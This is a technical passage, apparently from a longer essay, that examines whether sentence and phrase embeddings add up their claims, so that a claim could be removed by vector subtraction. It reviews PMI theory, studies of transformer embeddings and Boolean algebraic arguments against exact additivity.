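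This account also makes multiplication's better performance in 2010 weaker evidence against addition than it appears. The count vectors held ratios of probabilities, and *The Mechanism of Additive Composition* (Tian, Okazaki and Inui, 2015) points out that multiplying ratios amounts to adding their logarithms. In the worked example, 6 × 8 = 48 and log 6 + log 8 = log 48. If the entries had been PMIs, which are the logarithms of these ratios, the best-performing function would have been a sum. Zero has no logarithm, so the paper adds a small constant to every probability. The old scores also don't carry over exactly, because cosines between PMI vectors differ from cosines between ratio vectors.

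However, the "and" in this argument concerns context words, not truth. *Revisiting Additive Compositionality* (Naito, Yokoi and colleagues, 2021) reports that "hate" and "love" have a cosine similarity of about 0.5 in skip-gram vectors, because people use them in similar contexts. The paper also derives a formula for "or", which is the average of the words' vectors weighted by how common each word is. For two equally common words, that is half their sum, which points in the same direction as the "and" vector, so cosine similarity cannot distinguish the two.

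The evidence for "or" is, if anything, stronger. Naito and colleagues created 500 artificial words by replacing, for example, every "apple" and every "banana" in a copy of the text with one new word. The weighted average of the original words' vectors was almost always closer to the new word's vector than to any other of about two million. The test's design fits the formula perfectly, because each use of an artificial word stands for one original word or the other. Even so, a vector halfway between two words' vectors can be read as "one or the other" at least as naturally as "both".

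### How far the sum misses the phrase

The "and" argument becomes exact under an independence assumption. For a phrase ab, it requires that

p(ab | c) = p(a | c) × p(b | c) and p(ab) = p(a) × p(b)

Dividing the first equation by the second and taking logarithms gives PMI(ab, c) = PMI(a, c) + PMI(b, c) for every context word c. If the vectors reproduce the PMIs, the phrase's vector is the sum of the two word vectors.

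Trained vectors reproduce PMI only after some adjustment. Naito and colleagues found that it helps to first subtract the average word vector, weighted by word frequency. In one set of vectors, this made the sum of two word vectors 3.5 times as likely to have the right phrase among its 100 nearest neighbours. This average plays the same role as the constant k in the looser version of additivity.

Independence is the harder condition. In 2016, Paperno and Baroni, in *When the Whole Is Less Than the Sum of Its Parts*, worked out exactly what happens without it:

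PMI(ab, c) = PMI(a, c) + PMI(b, c) + PMI(ab | c) − PMI(ab)

PMI(ab) measures how much more often a and b form a phrase than their separate frequencies would predict, and PMI(ab | c) measures the same thing near the context word c. The difference between them is a correction to the sum, and it is zero if c has no effect on how strongly a and b are associated.

In practice, the correction to the sum is mostly negative. Using 2.8 billion words of text, Paperno and Baroni compared the vectors of 4,700 adjective–noun phrases with the sums of their adjective and noun vectors, looking at the entries where the phrase had a positive PMI. On average, these entries were lower than the sum for over 92% of the phrases, although only a little over 70% of the individual entries were lower. The mean PMI was 0.80 for the phrases, compared with 1.18 for the sum of the adjective mean (0.55) and the noun mean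 (0.63).

One reason is that adding the word vectors counts a shared topic twice. "Logical", "operator" and "logical operator" are all more common in texts that mention calculus. If that topic multiplies the probability of each by the same factor k, the phrase's PMI should include log k once, but the sum of the two words' PMIs includes it twice. Another reason is that the words in a phrase narrow each other's meaning. An operator can be a person who runs a machine, and an argument about cars can be logical, but "logical operator" rarely appears near "automobile".

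Double counting matters a great deal for subtraction. Taking the average noun's 0.63 from the average phrase's 0.80 leaves 0.17, less than a third of the adjective's 0.55. Subtracting the noun also removes the adjective's share of their common topic. Claims in one sentence usually share at least a subject. If an encoder behaved like these phrase vectors, subtracting "Curie was born in Paris" from the full Curie sentence would also remove much of the prize claim's information about Curie.

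Weighted addition cut the mean squared error from 0.75 to 0.39 and did better than methods with far more parameters. Subtracting one constant vector from every sum reduced the error only to 0.66, because the correction needed tends to grow with the PMIs of the words. Even with weighted addition, a typical entry was off by about 0.6, when the average entry was 0.80.

Tian and colleagues approach the same gap from the other side and prove a limit on how large it can get. They compare the average of two word vectors with the phrase's natural vector, meaning the one that would come from unlimited examples of the phrase itself. All the vectors have a length of about 1. Let π₁ be the share of the first word's occurrences that are not next to the second word, and π₂ the reverse. Under some assumptions about word frequencies, the distance between the average and the natural vector is at most

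√(½(π₁² + π₂² + π₁π₂))

Each word's vector mixes the contexts of the phrase with the contexts of the word's other uses. Averaging the vectors reinforces the contexts the words share, while the unrelated ones tend to cancel. If only a tenth of each word's uses fall outside the phrase, both shares are 0.1 and the limit is 0.12. If nine tenths do, both shares are 0.9 and the limit is 1.10. When both shares are 1, the limit is 1.22, which is also the distance between a phrase vector and the average of two words unrelated to it and to each other, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything.

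Recovering a word's vector from a phrase's is harder still. If the phrase vector is roughly the average of two word vectors, then one word vector is roughly twice the phrase vector minus the other. Doubling the phrase vector doubles its error, so the limits of 0.12 and 1.10 become 0.24 and 2.20. The second is larger than the distance between opposite vectors of length 1, which is 2. These are worst cases, but Tian and colleagues report that real errors came close to the limit. So an approximation that is good enough to represent a phrase may be far too rough to recover one of its words.

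### Phrases in transformer embeddings

Modern encoders don't have to represent a phrase as the sum of its words' vectors, yet addition approximates the phrase's vector surprisingly well. In *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025) tested addition on 8,956 English compounds, such as "bookstore" and "waterfall", with embedding models from Google, Mistral and OpenAI. The average cosine between a compound's embedding and the sum of its two words' embeddings was 0.85 for Google and Mistral and 0.61 for OpenAI. Componentwise multiplication, which had performed best in 2010, scored about zero.

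Ridge regression, which learns a separate linear transformation for each of the two positions, raised the averages to 0.92, 0.91 and 0.77. This method is still additive in a broad sense, and it outperformed a small neural network. To remove a word, an editor would subtract its transformed vector and then reverse the transformation applied to the other word.

Addition worked just as well on 10,000 invented compounds such as "zoodough". Nagar and colleagues take this as a sign that addition works because of the architecture and not the training data. But invented words may be the easiest case, because "zoodough" never appeared in the training data, which leaves little besides "zoo" and "dough" to determine its vector.

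A cosine of 0.85 also allows more error than one might expect. If two vectors of length 1 have that cosine, the part of one at right angles to the other has length √(1 − 0.85²), or about 0.53. For OpenAI's average cosine of 0.61, that length is about 0.79. Rescaling the sum cannot remove this part, and it stays in the result when the editor subtracts one of the words.

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested subtraction in the hidden states of the 2023 language model Llama-2-7b. They checked sums such as Athens − Greece + China, which should give Beijing. These sums swap one country for another, so they are closer to replacing a claim than to deleting one. In the raw hidden states, the right word was the nearest neighbour 47% of the time.

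Feucht and colleagues suspected that other information, such as a word's spelling, was interfering with the arithmetic. Attention heads move information between positions in a text, and earlier work had identified some that copy a word's meaning rather than its exact form. Feucht and colleagues combined the weights of 80 such heads into one matrix and multiplied the hidden states by it before doing the arithmetic. Accuracy rose to 80%, and stayed about as high when they reduced the matrix to 256 dimensions, compared with the model's 4,096. A similar matrix built from heads that copy exact words worked better for changes of form, such as coding − code + dance = dancing.

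Subtraction may therefore work poorly in real models partly because it acts on everything in the vector at once. A claim might be removed more cleanly in a subspace that holds only the relevant kind of content. But the 80% figure is the share of cases in which the right answer ranked above the other words in the same exercise. Even in those cases, the result could be some distance from the true vector for Beijing. When the arithmetic failed on changes of word form, the nearest neighbour was often one of the words used in the sum, so the result had hardly moved from its starting point.

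### From phrases to whole claims

Most of these experiments test whether a sum is similar to the right phrase, which is much easier than recovering a part, and high scores can be misleading. In the compound experiment, the older encoder BERT had an average cosine of 0.89 for simple addition, higher than the Google, Mistral or OpenAI models. But Nagar and colleagues also measured cosines between random pairs of compounds, and for BERT these overlapped heavily with the scores for the correct sums. BERT's vectors are all rather similar, so a high cosine is weak evidence that a sum matches its phrase.

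Naito and colleagues avoid this problem by ranking the right answer according to how many other words are at least as close to the sum. For sums like Thailand + capital = Bangkok, the average of one divided by the rank was between 0.03 and 0.08 across all their vectors, where 1 would mean that the right answer always came first. Even the best score, 0.08, is what they would get if every right answer ranked about thirteenth. The same kind of vector can therefore look additive by one measure and score poorly on another. Ranking, the stricter measure, matters more for deletion because an editor needs the remainder itself, not just something close to it.

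Unlike "red ball," which only names something, "ball is red-colored" makes a claim that could be false. In the Google and Mistral embeddings, the vector for "red ball" was closer to the sum of the vectors for "red" and "ball" than to the vector for "ball is red-colored." Addition seems to capture which concepts are present, but this doesn't show that a statement's vector is a sum of anything.

The theory gives little reason for optimism here either. The limit that Tian and colleagues prove is useful for words that mostly occur side by side, but claims seldom occur together. For example, almost no sentences saying that someone was born in Paris also say that the same person won two Nobel Prizes. If the theorem extended to claims, the share of each claim's occurrences that appear without the other would be close to 1, where the theorem guarantees nothing.

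A plain sum of word vectors also ignores word order. "France is larger than Poland" is true and "Poland is larger than France" is false, but they contain the same words, so their word vectors add up to the same vector. So no subtraction or projection could remove the false claim from one and leave the true claim in the other.

Tian and colleagues show that addition can reflect word order if each word has two vectors, one for when it comes first in a phrase and one for when it comes second. They label nearby and distant context words differently and shift the window by one word depending on the side, so the labels agree only if the words are in the right order. The sum for "tax rate" then differs from the sum for "rate tax", and the same kind of error limit still applies. But "rate" no longer has a single vector, so subtracting it requires knowing which position it held. Subtracting a whole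 claim would require knowing who did what to whom.

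## Checking whether a sentence embedding is the sum of its claims

Three kinds of test can show whether an encoder builds a sentence's vector by adding up its claims. In the table, s is a sentence, p is one of its claims, and E is the encoder's embedding.

| Test | What should hold | What a pass would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the sentence from its claims | E(s) is a weighted sum of the claims' own embeddings | Describing a sentence's vector in terms of its claims |
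| Predict an unseen combination | Vectors learned for the parts add up to the vector of a new combination | Using a part's vector in combinations that played no role in learning it |
| Remove the same claim from many sentences | E(s with p) − E(s without p) is the same for every s | Deleting the claim by subtracting one fixed vector |

Rebuilding is the least informative test for an editor, because the right weights may differ between sentences, and finding them requires the vectors of all the other claims. Subtraction could still work if rebuilding failed, because it requires only that the claim shift every sentence's vector by the same amount, even if that amount differs from E(p), the vector of the claim as a sentence of its own.

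### Rebuilding a sentence from its claims

Li and colleagues tried the rebuilding test in a pilot with 48 sentences, which five language models had split into claims. They projected each sentence's embedding onto the span of its claims' embeddings (all weighted sums of them) and measured the residual, the part left over. A residual of 0 means the claims' embeddings rebuild the sentence's embedding exactly, and 1 means they contribute nothing. The residual was 0.94 for MiniLM, a small encoder from 2021, and 0.9999 for Qwen3, from 2025. They concluded that a sentence's embedding is not a linear combination of its claims' embeddings.

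They also report that the raw cosine between a sentence and a claim was 0.68 to 0.71, whether or not the claim belonged to the sentence. But these cosines and the residuals cannot both describe the same vectors. In the Curie toy, the full sentence (3, 2) has a cosine of 0.87 with the prize claim (1, 2), so the prize claim alone leaves a residual of about 0.5. Including the birthplace claim brings it down to 0. More claims can only lower the residual, so for any single claim

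residual ≤ √(1 − cos²)

If a sentence has a cosine of 0.68 with one of its claims, its residual can be at most 0.73. At a cosine of 0.71, the maximum is 0.70. A residual of 0.94 is possible only if the sentence has a cosine of 0.34 or less with every claim, and a residual of 0.9999 only if each of those cosines is 0.014 or less.

A different definition of the residual doesn't resolve the conflict. If 0.94 were a squared length, the highest possible cosine would be even lower, at about 0.24. The paper also reports that the claims cover 0.08 to 0.14 of the sentence's direction, which fits a residual with an ordinary length of 0.94, since 1 − 0.94² is about 0.12. But a single claim with a raw cosine of 0.7 would already cover 0.49. So the residual is probably an ordinary length, and the vectors must have been transformed in some way that the paper doesn't mention at this point.

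The Qwen3 residual of 0.9999 is also odd because it means that all of a sentence's claims together cover only about 0.0002 of the sentence's vector. In 2,560 dimensions, the larger of the two Qwen3 sizes in the study, a single random vector would cover about 0.0004 on average. The sentences would therefore be less related to their own claims than to random directions, which makes no sense as a finding about meaning.

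The most likely cause is whitening, a linear transformation that removes correlations between a vector's entries and gives the data the same spread in every direction. *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable* (Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) shows that when a dataset has no more points than dimensions, whitening puts every point at right angles to every other. If those points were the sentences and claims, every residual would be 1, regardless of the texts' content. Li and colleagues fitted whitening to the evaluation sentences in their pilot, and withdrew the pilot's regression results for that reason.

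This would also explain why the two encoders differ. MiniLM's vectors have 384 dimensions and Qwen3's have 1,024 or 2,560. Forty-eight sentences and their claims from five models could easily come to more than 384 vectors but fewer than 2,560. Whitening would then force exact right angles on Qwen3's vectors but not on MiniLM's. An appendix describes the geometric results as either recomputed under a sounder protocol or "pilot-scale", but it doesn't specify which applies to the residuals. Until someone settles this, neither residual is good evidence against additive composition.

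### What raw vectors would show

Residuals from raw vectors would be lower, but they could mislead in the other direction because many encoders, like BERT, give all texts a large common component. In *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transportation research, the median cosine between the embeddings of two arbitrary papers was 0.833. It fell to −0.010 after the analysts subtracted the average vector, projected out the strongest remaining direction and rescaled each entry. The size of the common component varies widely between models. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) reports average cosines between random pairs of vectors ranging from 0.059 for word2vec to 0.997 for GPT-2.

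Suppose every pair of vectors has a cosine of 0.7 only because of this common component. Four claims from unrelated sentences would then rebuild a sentence with a residual of about 0.61. That is much lower than 0.94, but it would reflect only the common component, not what the sentence claims. A fair test would first subtract an average embedding computed on separate text, then compare the residual from a sentence's own claims with the residual from the same number of claims taken from elsewhere in the article.

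The raw cosines may be better evidence against plain addition than the residuals. In the same example, the sum of four claims has a cosine of 0.88 with each of them and 0.80 with a claim outside the sum. Li and colleagues found no such gap. However, they were trying to detect claims that a language model had made up, and some of these may have been near misses, such as Curie being born in Lyon. Even an additive encoder might show little gap for those.

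### The number of claims and their identity

Li and colleagues conclude more broadly that an embedding records how many claims a sentence makes but not which ones. Their evidence for the first part is much stronger than for the second. They fitted a linear probe to predict the number of claims from the embeddings of 5,062 sentences and tested it on 539 others. With MiniLM embeddings, the probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 with human counts.

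Most of that correlation comes from sentence length, since counting tokens alone gives 0.81. But with length controlled for, the probe's correlation was still 0.49, while the token count's fell to about zero. Given two sentences of equal length with different numbers of claims, the probes for the three encoders picked the one with more claims 67% to 71% of the time. They did worse on dense sentences, predicting an average of only 9.1 to 9.5 claims when the annotators had found eleven or more.

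The evidence that the embeddings don't record which claims a sentence makes is weaker, because nobody in the study trained a probe to detect whether a given claim was present. The tests used cosines, spans and similar measures with no learned weights, and a linear probe can succeed where a cosine fails. After whitening across the whole corpus, the cosines correlated at about 0.30 with an entailment judge's scores, which hints at some usable information. In any case, knowing the number of claims doesn't help with deletion. An editor who knows that the Curie sentence makes two claims still doesn't know which part of its vector concerns Paris.

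### Averaging for "and", subtracting for "and not"

Another way to assess sums of claims is to check whether a classifier can use them as if they were embeddings of real sentences. *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings* tested "and" and "not" this way, using 150 premises. Each premise comes with two hypotheses that follow from it and one that contradicts it. For example, one premise describes two children sitting on a red picnic blanket and eating sandwiches. The hypotheses that follow are that people are eating and that people are sitting on a blanket, and the contradicting one is that people are sitting directly on the grass.

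A classifier trained on ordinary sentence pairs scored whether the premise entailed the average or the difference of two hypotheses' vectors. The table gives its AUC for two encoders, MiniLM and the larger MPNet. In half the runs, the classifier also received the difference between the premise and hypothesis vectors.

| Encoder and classifier input | "And", by averaging | "And not", by subtracting |
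|---|---|---|
| MiniLM, two vectors | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| MiniLM, two vectors and their difference | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| MPNet, two vectors | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| MPNet, two vectors and their difference | 0.90 | 0.69 |

Averaging does well on this test, but the test is easy. The classifier only has to score "eating and on a blanket" above "eating and on the grass", which it can do if the average keeps some trace of the contradiction. The experimenters did not check whether the average resembled the encoder's own vector for a sentence that makes both claims. They also left out examples in which one of the models had misjudged a hypothesis on its own, so the individual hypotheses were already easy to classify.

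Another problem with subtraction is that it cancels any component the two vectors have in common. Averaging keeps that component, so two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.7 have an average of length 0.92. The classifier was trained only on vectors of real sentences, which would all include the common component, so some of the errors on "and not" may come from its absence. Deleting a claim from a sentence by subtracting the claim's full embedding could cause the same problem, because that embedding includes the common component as well as the claim. This is why the looser version of additivity has a separate constant k.

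The paper's own method represents each sentence by a subspace, which is a set of directions, and represents "not" by the directions at right angles to that subspace. After training on the same sentence pairs, it reached AUCs of 0.90 to 0.96 on "and not". The training data contained enough information, so the single vectors' weak scores come from how they represented or combined that information.

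Search systems that use single vectors have a similar problem. *Reproducing Complex Set-Compositional Information Retrieval* (2026) notes that compressing a query into one embedding makes it hard to enforce several independent constraints. *NSFL* (2026) reports that standard retrievers often give different logical operators the same "union-like" representation, and that "not" frequently acts as noise. Part of the problem comes from vector addition itself, regardless of the encoder.

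### Predicting an unseen combination of attributes

Guo and colleagues, who also used MiniLM as one of their encoders, got much more encouraging results from the second kind of test. They used 2,458 sentences that people might say to a virtual assistant. For example, a request for an adventure film at a named cinema in Newark has the labels "location", "theater name" and "genre". The sentences had 47 labels between them, in 90 combinations of three or four.

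They averaged the embeddings of all the sentences with the same combination of labels, about 27 per combination. They then predicted each average from label vectors fitted to the other 89 averages. As a control, they repeated the procedure with the labels shuffled between combinations.

| Encoder | Cosine | Cosine, shuffled | In top five | In top five, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 0.78 | 0.49 | 59% | 4% |
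| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.78 | 0.49 | 57% | 4% |
| Llama-2-7b | 0.94 | 0.82 | 52% | 5% |

"In top five" means that the true average was among the five nearest to the prediction. This was the case for more than half of the combinations with each of the three encoders, so the embeddings have substantial additive structure. The cosines have to be compared with the shuffled-label control. Llama's cosine is by far the highest, but it is already 0.82 with shuffled labels, and the right combination is in the top five least often for Llama.

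The results for separate layers suggest that this structure comes largely from which words a sentence contains. At layer 0, MiniLM has looked up a vector for each token but has not yet mixed information between them, so averaging these vectors gives little more than a bag of words. The right combination was still in the top five 59% of the time, the same as at the final layer. The rate peaked at 66% in between.

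A BERT model with random, untrained weights scored 44%, compared with 48% after two million training steps. Guo and colleagues emphasize the cosines, which show almost no gap between true and shuffled labels before training, and conclude that additivity emerges as the model learns. But the ranking results suggest that much of the additivity was present before training. Requests with the same labels tend to contain similar words, and averages of word vectors add up almost by construction.

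### Why attributes may add where claims do not

Averaging over sentences probably helps a great deal. Besides its claims, a sentence's embedding reflects its wording, the names in it and any interaction between its parts. If these effects were independent from one sentence to the next, averaging 27 sentences would make them about five times smaller, and the label vectors would only have to predict what the sentences have in common. When someone edits a single sentence's vector, these effects remain at full size.

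A label also specifies a type of content but not its value. "Location" applies equally to Newark and Oakland, so the vector for "location" represents a typical place. A comparable vector for "birthplace" would be the same for "Curie was born in Paris" and "Curie was born in Warsaw", though only the second is true. Subtracting it from the false sentence would remove what is typical of birthplaces but leave whatever distinguishes Paris from other cities, which is the false part.

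Labels also don't identify which subject has the property. The label "location" could apply to the cinema, the customer or the film's setting, and the label vectors would be the same. According to *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026), single-vector embeddings often under-encode which property belongs to which subject, along with word order and the scope of negation. The positive result for attributes would therefore be compatible with a negative result for claims, even for the same encoder.

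Guo and colleagues note that imperfect labels can also make an encoder look less additive than it is. A cinema's name may reveal its location, for example, so a sentence can contain location information without having a location label. Claims overlap in the same way. "Curie taught at the Sorbonne" contains information about Paris without mentioning the city, and removing the claim that she was born in Paris should not affect that information.

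### Looking for a constant shift

Barančíková and Bojar (2019), in *In Search for Linear Relations in Sentence Embedding Spaces*, made an early attempt at the third kind of test, using the encoders of the time. They searched 982,000 sentence pairs for ones that differed only by a small edit, such as changing "man" to "woman", and kept 60 edits that each occurred in at least 20 pairs. The most common edit added the word "sad", for example changing "a man" to "a sad man", so reversing it removes a claim about the man's mood.

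Researchers took about 4,200 pairs, each made up of a sentence and an edited version of it, and subtracted one embedding from the other. A clustering algorithm then grouped these differences without using any information about which edits had produced them. If an edit shifts every sentence's embedding by the same vector, its differences should end up in one cluster. The researchers scored the match between clusters and edits with the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for random groups and 1 for a perfect match. The score averaged 0.39 over seven encoders and was highest, at 0.58, for a version of InferSent. Adding the two embeddings instead of subtracting them gave 0.03.

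So the same edit tends to shift different sentences in similar ways. But clustering only requires an edit's shifts to be closer to each other than to the shifts from other edits, so two shifts in the same cluster may still differ considerably. Barančíková and Bojar hoped that a shift measured on one pair of sentences could be applied to any other sentence, but they did not test this.

They examined one encoder, ELMo, more closely. In a plot of how its sentence vectors changed when a word was removed, removing "two" from the start of a sentence could not be distinguished from removing "three", nor removing "white" from removing "black". The change seems to reflect mainly that a number or a colour was removed, and much less which one. The label vectors have the same problem, because removing a false "three" requires the part that is specific to three.

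Barančíková and Bojar also had doubts about using ELMo as their example. They had averaged its word vectors to get sentence embeddings, and most of the edits changed a single word. The differences between the sentence embeddings may therefore have been little more than differences between word vectors. InferSent, which scored highest, had been trained on the collection that supplied most of the pairs.

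### Subtracting one part of a fused sentence

Bansal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Set-Theoretic Compositionality of Sentence Embeddings*, came closer to deleting a whole claim. They had GPT-3.5 fuse pairs of adjacent sentences from news articles. In many of their examples, A is the fused sentence, B is one of the originals, and D is the other original, which should remain after B is removed. They tested 16 encoders on whether the vector E(A) − E(B) was more similar to E(D) than to E(B).

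MiniLM passed most often, in 76% of cases. OpenAI's Ada-2 passed in 56%, Qwen2.5 in 49% and RoBERTa in 43%. These figures are averages over several margins by which the first similarity had to exceed the second.

But the test is easier than it looks, because subtracting B produces a vector that points away from B. If the embeddings of A and B have equal length and a cosine of c, the cosine between E(A) − E(B) and E(B) is always

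−√((1 − c)/2)

For c = 0.7, B's cosine with the difference vector is −0.39. An unrelated sentence that is equally similar to A and B has a cosine of 0, so it would beat B by 0.39. Passing by a wide margin therefore doesn't show that the subtraction produced anything like D. A low score is also hard to interpret. If an encoder gives all sentences similar vectors, so that c is 0.98, an unrelated sentence beats B by only 0.10 and may miss the required margin. A stricter test would be whether D is nearer to the difference vector than thousands of other sentences are.

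The choice of examples also favoured subtraction. Bansal and colleagues kept only pairs of original sentences with a cosine similarity below 0.25, so B and D had little in common. Claims within one sentence usually overlap more, if only because they share a subject.

Another of their results is evidence against exact addition. If B is (1, 0) and D is (0, 1), their exact sum A is (1, 1), which lies 45 degrees from B, while D lies 90 degrees from B, well beyond A. Bansal and colleagues expected D to lie close to A, and counted it as a success when it did. After they projected D onto the plane through A and B, the results for Ada-2 clustered around A, and those for the other encoders were similar. This makes sense if an encoder simply gives a fused sentence and its parts similar vectors. But subtracting B from A gives a vector on the far side of A from B, away from where they found D.

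## Why addition conflicts with the rules of "and" and "not"

The experiments so far measured how close real encoders come to adding up claims. It follows from algebra that an encoder can't add them exactly if it always gives the same vector to sentences that make the same claims.

### Saying the same thing twice

"Curie won two Nobel Prizes, and Curie won two Nobel Prizes" claims no more than either half does. If p is the claim about the prizes, then "p and p" should have the same vector as p, and addition gives

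E(p) = E(p and p) = E(p) + E(p)

Subtracting E(p) from both sides leaves E(p) = 0. The argument holds for any claim p, so every claim gets the zero vector.

In 1863, the mathematician George Boole and the economist William Stanley Jevons argued about whether x + x = x, in letters quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Boole*. Boole wrote logic as algebra, with symbols for classes of things and a plus sign for putting two classes together. Jevons thought the equation was obviously true, since a class gains no members when combined with itself. Boole refused to accept this. Under the ordinary rules of algebra, x + x = x implies x = 0, so every class would be empty. He kept ordinary algebra and allowed x + y only when the two classes have no members in common. Editing vectors by subtraction also relies on ordinary algebra, so it has the same problem.

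### Constants, weights and averages

Adding a constant k doesn't help. If E(p and q) = E(p) + E(q) + k, then setting q = p gives E(p) = 2E(p) + k, so E(p) = −k. Every claim then has the same vector, −k, including "Curie was born in Paris" and "Curie was born in Warsaw".

With weights a and b as well, repetition gives

(1 − a − b)·E(p) = k

Unless the weights add up to 1, this again fixes E(p) at the same value for every claim. If they add up to 1, k must be zero. The order of the claims shouldn't matter either, because "p and q" means the same as "q and p". So the weights must be equal, and each is one half.

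This leaves averaging, which handles repetition well, since the average of E(p) and E(p) is E(p). It fails with a third claim r:

E((p and q) and r) = ¼E(p) + ¼E(q) + ½E(r)

E(p and (q and r)) = ½E(p) + ¼E(q) + ¼E(r)

Both sentences make the same three claims, so their vectors should be equal. But that requires E(p) = E(r), which again means all claims have the same vector.

An encoder could instead average all n claims at once, giving each a weight of 1/n. This is consistent as long as the claims don't overlap, but the weights now depend on how many claims there are. To delete q from a sentence s, the editor would compute

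(n·E(s) − E(q)) / (n − 1)

In the Curie toy example, the average of the prize claim (1, 2) and the birthplace claim (2, 0) is (1.5, 1). Multiplying the average by two, the number of claims, and subtracting (2, 0) gives back the prize claim. An editor could therefore make some use of the number of claims, which Li and colleagues could roughly predict from an embedding.

### Counting shared content once

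Boole's restriction suggests a better repair. Suppose that a sentence's content is a set of atomic claims, each of which could be true or false regardless of the others. Each atomic claim has a vector, and the sentence's vector is the sum over the set, with every atomic claim counted once however often the sentence states it. For two sentences A and B, this means

E(A and B) = E(A) + E(B) − E(shared part)

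where the shared part is whatever atomic claims A and B have in common. If A and B are the same, the shared part is A itself and the formula returns E(A). Order and grouping make no difference, because a set has neither.

*Discovering An Algebra of Classes in the Algebra of Numbers* (Burris, 2023) traces the same identity through the history of logic. Boole wrote the class of things that are x or y as x + y − xy. In 1933, Hassler Whitney represented a class by a function that is 1 for its members and 0 for everything else. With these functions, anything in both classes would get a 2 if xy were not subtracted.

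Rearranging the formula shows what an editor has to take away to leave exactly B:

E(A and B) − E(B) = E(A) − E(shared part)

Subtracting all of E(A) is right only if the rest of the sentence shares nothing with A. If A always shares the same content with the rest, such as its subject, the editor can still subtract one fixed vector, but a smaller one. If the overlap varies between sentences, no fixed vector works for all of them.

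Here is a small case, with three atomic claims about Curie.

| Atomic claim | Vector |
|---|---|
| She was born in France. | (2, 0, 0) |
| She was born in a capital city. | (0, 1, 0) |
| She was a Nobel laureate. | (0, 0, 3) |

"Curie was born in Paris" is equivalent to the first two together, because France has only one capital, so its vector is (2, 1, 0). "Curie was a laureate born in a capital city" is equivalent to the last two together, so its vector is (0, 1, 3). The Paris claim therefore entails part of the laureate claim, namely that Curie was born in a capital city. That part is true because she was born in Warsaw, which is also a capital.

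Plain addition gives (2, 2, 3) for the two claims together, while counting the capital only once gives (2, 1, 3). Subtracting the full Paris vector, (2, 1, 0), from (2, 1, 3) leaves (0, 0, 3), which loses the true information that Curie was born in a capital. Subtracting only the unshared part, (2, 0, 0), leaves (0, 1, 3), which is exactly the laureate claim. The edit is easier with plain addition, because one copy of the capital remains after the full Paris vector is subtracted: (2, 2, 3) − (2, 1, 0) = (0, 1, 3).

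"Curie, who was born in Paris, was a Nobel laureate" contains the same three atomic claims, so its vector is also (2, 1, 3). Deleting the Paris clause should leave only "Curie was a Nobel laureate", or (0, 0, 3). The two sentences have the same vector but need different edits, so no operation on the vector alone, linear or not, can get both right. The editor can avoid this by deleting atomic claims instead of clauses. Removing only "born in France" leaves (0, 1, 3) in both cases. This is the cautious choice because it keeps whatever is true.

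Many claims don't divide this neatly. "Curie was born in Paris" entails "Curie was born in Europe", but it is hard to name an independent claim that could be added to the second to get the first. The obvious candidate is "if she was born in Europe, she was born in Paris", the kind of conditional that caused problems for Hudson's remainders.

### What "not" adds to the problem

A natural way to represent "not" is to flip the vector's sign, so that E(not p) = −E(p) and a double negation restores the original. Combined with addition, this gives

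E(not (p and q)) = −E(p) − E(q) = E(not p and not q)

Let p be the claim that Curie was born in Paris and q the claim that she won two Nobel Prizes. "Not (p and q)" is true and "(not p) and (not q)" is false, but they get the same vector. The sign flip also gives "p and not p" the zero vector for every p, so these contradictions can't be distinguished from each other or from saying nothing.

Boole represented "not" differently, as 1 − x. For whole statements, he used x for the cases in which a statement is true and multiplication for "and". The two claims about Curie give four cases.

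| Statement | Both true | Only Paris true | Only prizes true | Neither true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Paris | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Won two prizes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both claims | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Not born in Paris | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Repeating a claim changes nothing here because 1 × 1 = 1 and 0 × 0 = 0, and the rules for "and" and "not" all hold. But deleting a claim now requires addition. To get from "both claims" to "won two prizes", the editor has to add back the case in which only the prize claim is true, which is the actual case. The added term is q × (1 − p), which depends on the claim the editor wants to keep, so no fixed vector will work. The representation also grows quickly. Twelve independent claims have 2¹², or 4,096, cases, which would use every dimension of the largest Qwen3 embedding.

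Lewis (2020), in *Towards Logical Negation in Compositional Distributional Semantics*, adapts the 1 − x idea to word meanings. In the simplest case, "dog" is represented by a matrix that projects onto its direction, and "not dog" by the identity matrix minus that matrix, which covers every direction at right angles to "dog". Hermann, Grefenstette and Blunsom (2013), in *"Not not bad" is not "bad"*, had argued for a milder kind of negation, since something that is "not red" still has a colour and should stay close to the other colours. They proposed flipping only the part of the vector that specifies the colour, and shrinking that part a little, because "not bad" is weaker than "good".

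They also found that addition gets in the way of even this milder "not". In the models they examined, each word has a vector v for its meaning and a matrix M for its effect on neighbouring words. With the nonlinear steps removed, a phrase made of words a and b gets

vector: M_a·v_b + M_b·v_a

matrix: M_a + M_b

In "not blue", the matrix for "not" has to flip part of the vector for "blue", so it can't be zero. But "not blue" should affect its neighbours just as "blue" does, because a car that is not blue is still a car. If the two words' matrices are added, the matrix for "not" must therefore be zero. Hermann and colleagues resolve the contradiction by giving each word a weight that controls how much of its matrix carries over to the phrase. They set the weight for "not" to zero, so addition works only because the matrix for "not" is left out of the sum.

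### Vectors that also record wording

The arguments about repetition and regrouping assume that a vector depends only on what a sentence claims. Real embeddings also reflect its wording. Li and colleagues note that researchers have long probed embeddings for sentence length, word content and word order. An encoder may give "p and p" a different vector from p. If it does, E(p) need not be exactly zero.

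This reply is a weaker defense of addition than it seems. Suppose repeating a claim p moves its vector E(p) by d, so that E(p and p) = E(p) + d. Addition is correct only if d = E(p), meaning the repetition changes the vector as much as the first statement did. An encoder whose vectors barely change when a claim is repeated cannot be additive for repeated claims, though it might be nearly additive for unrelated ones.

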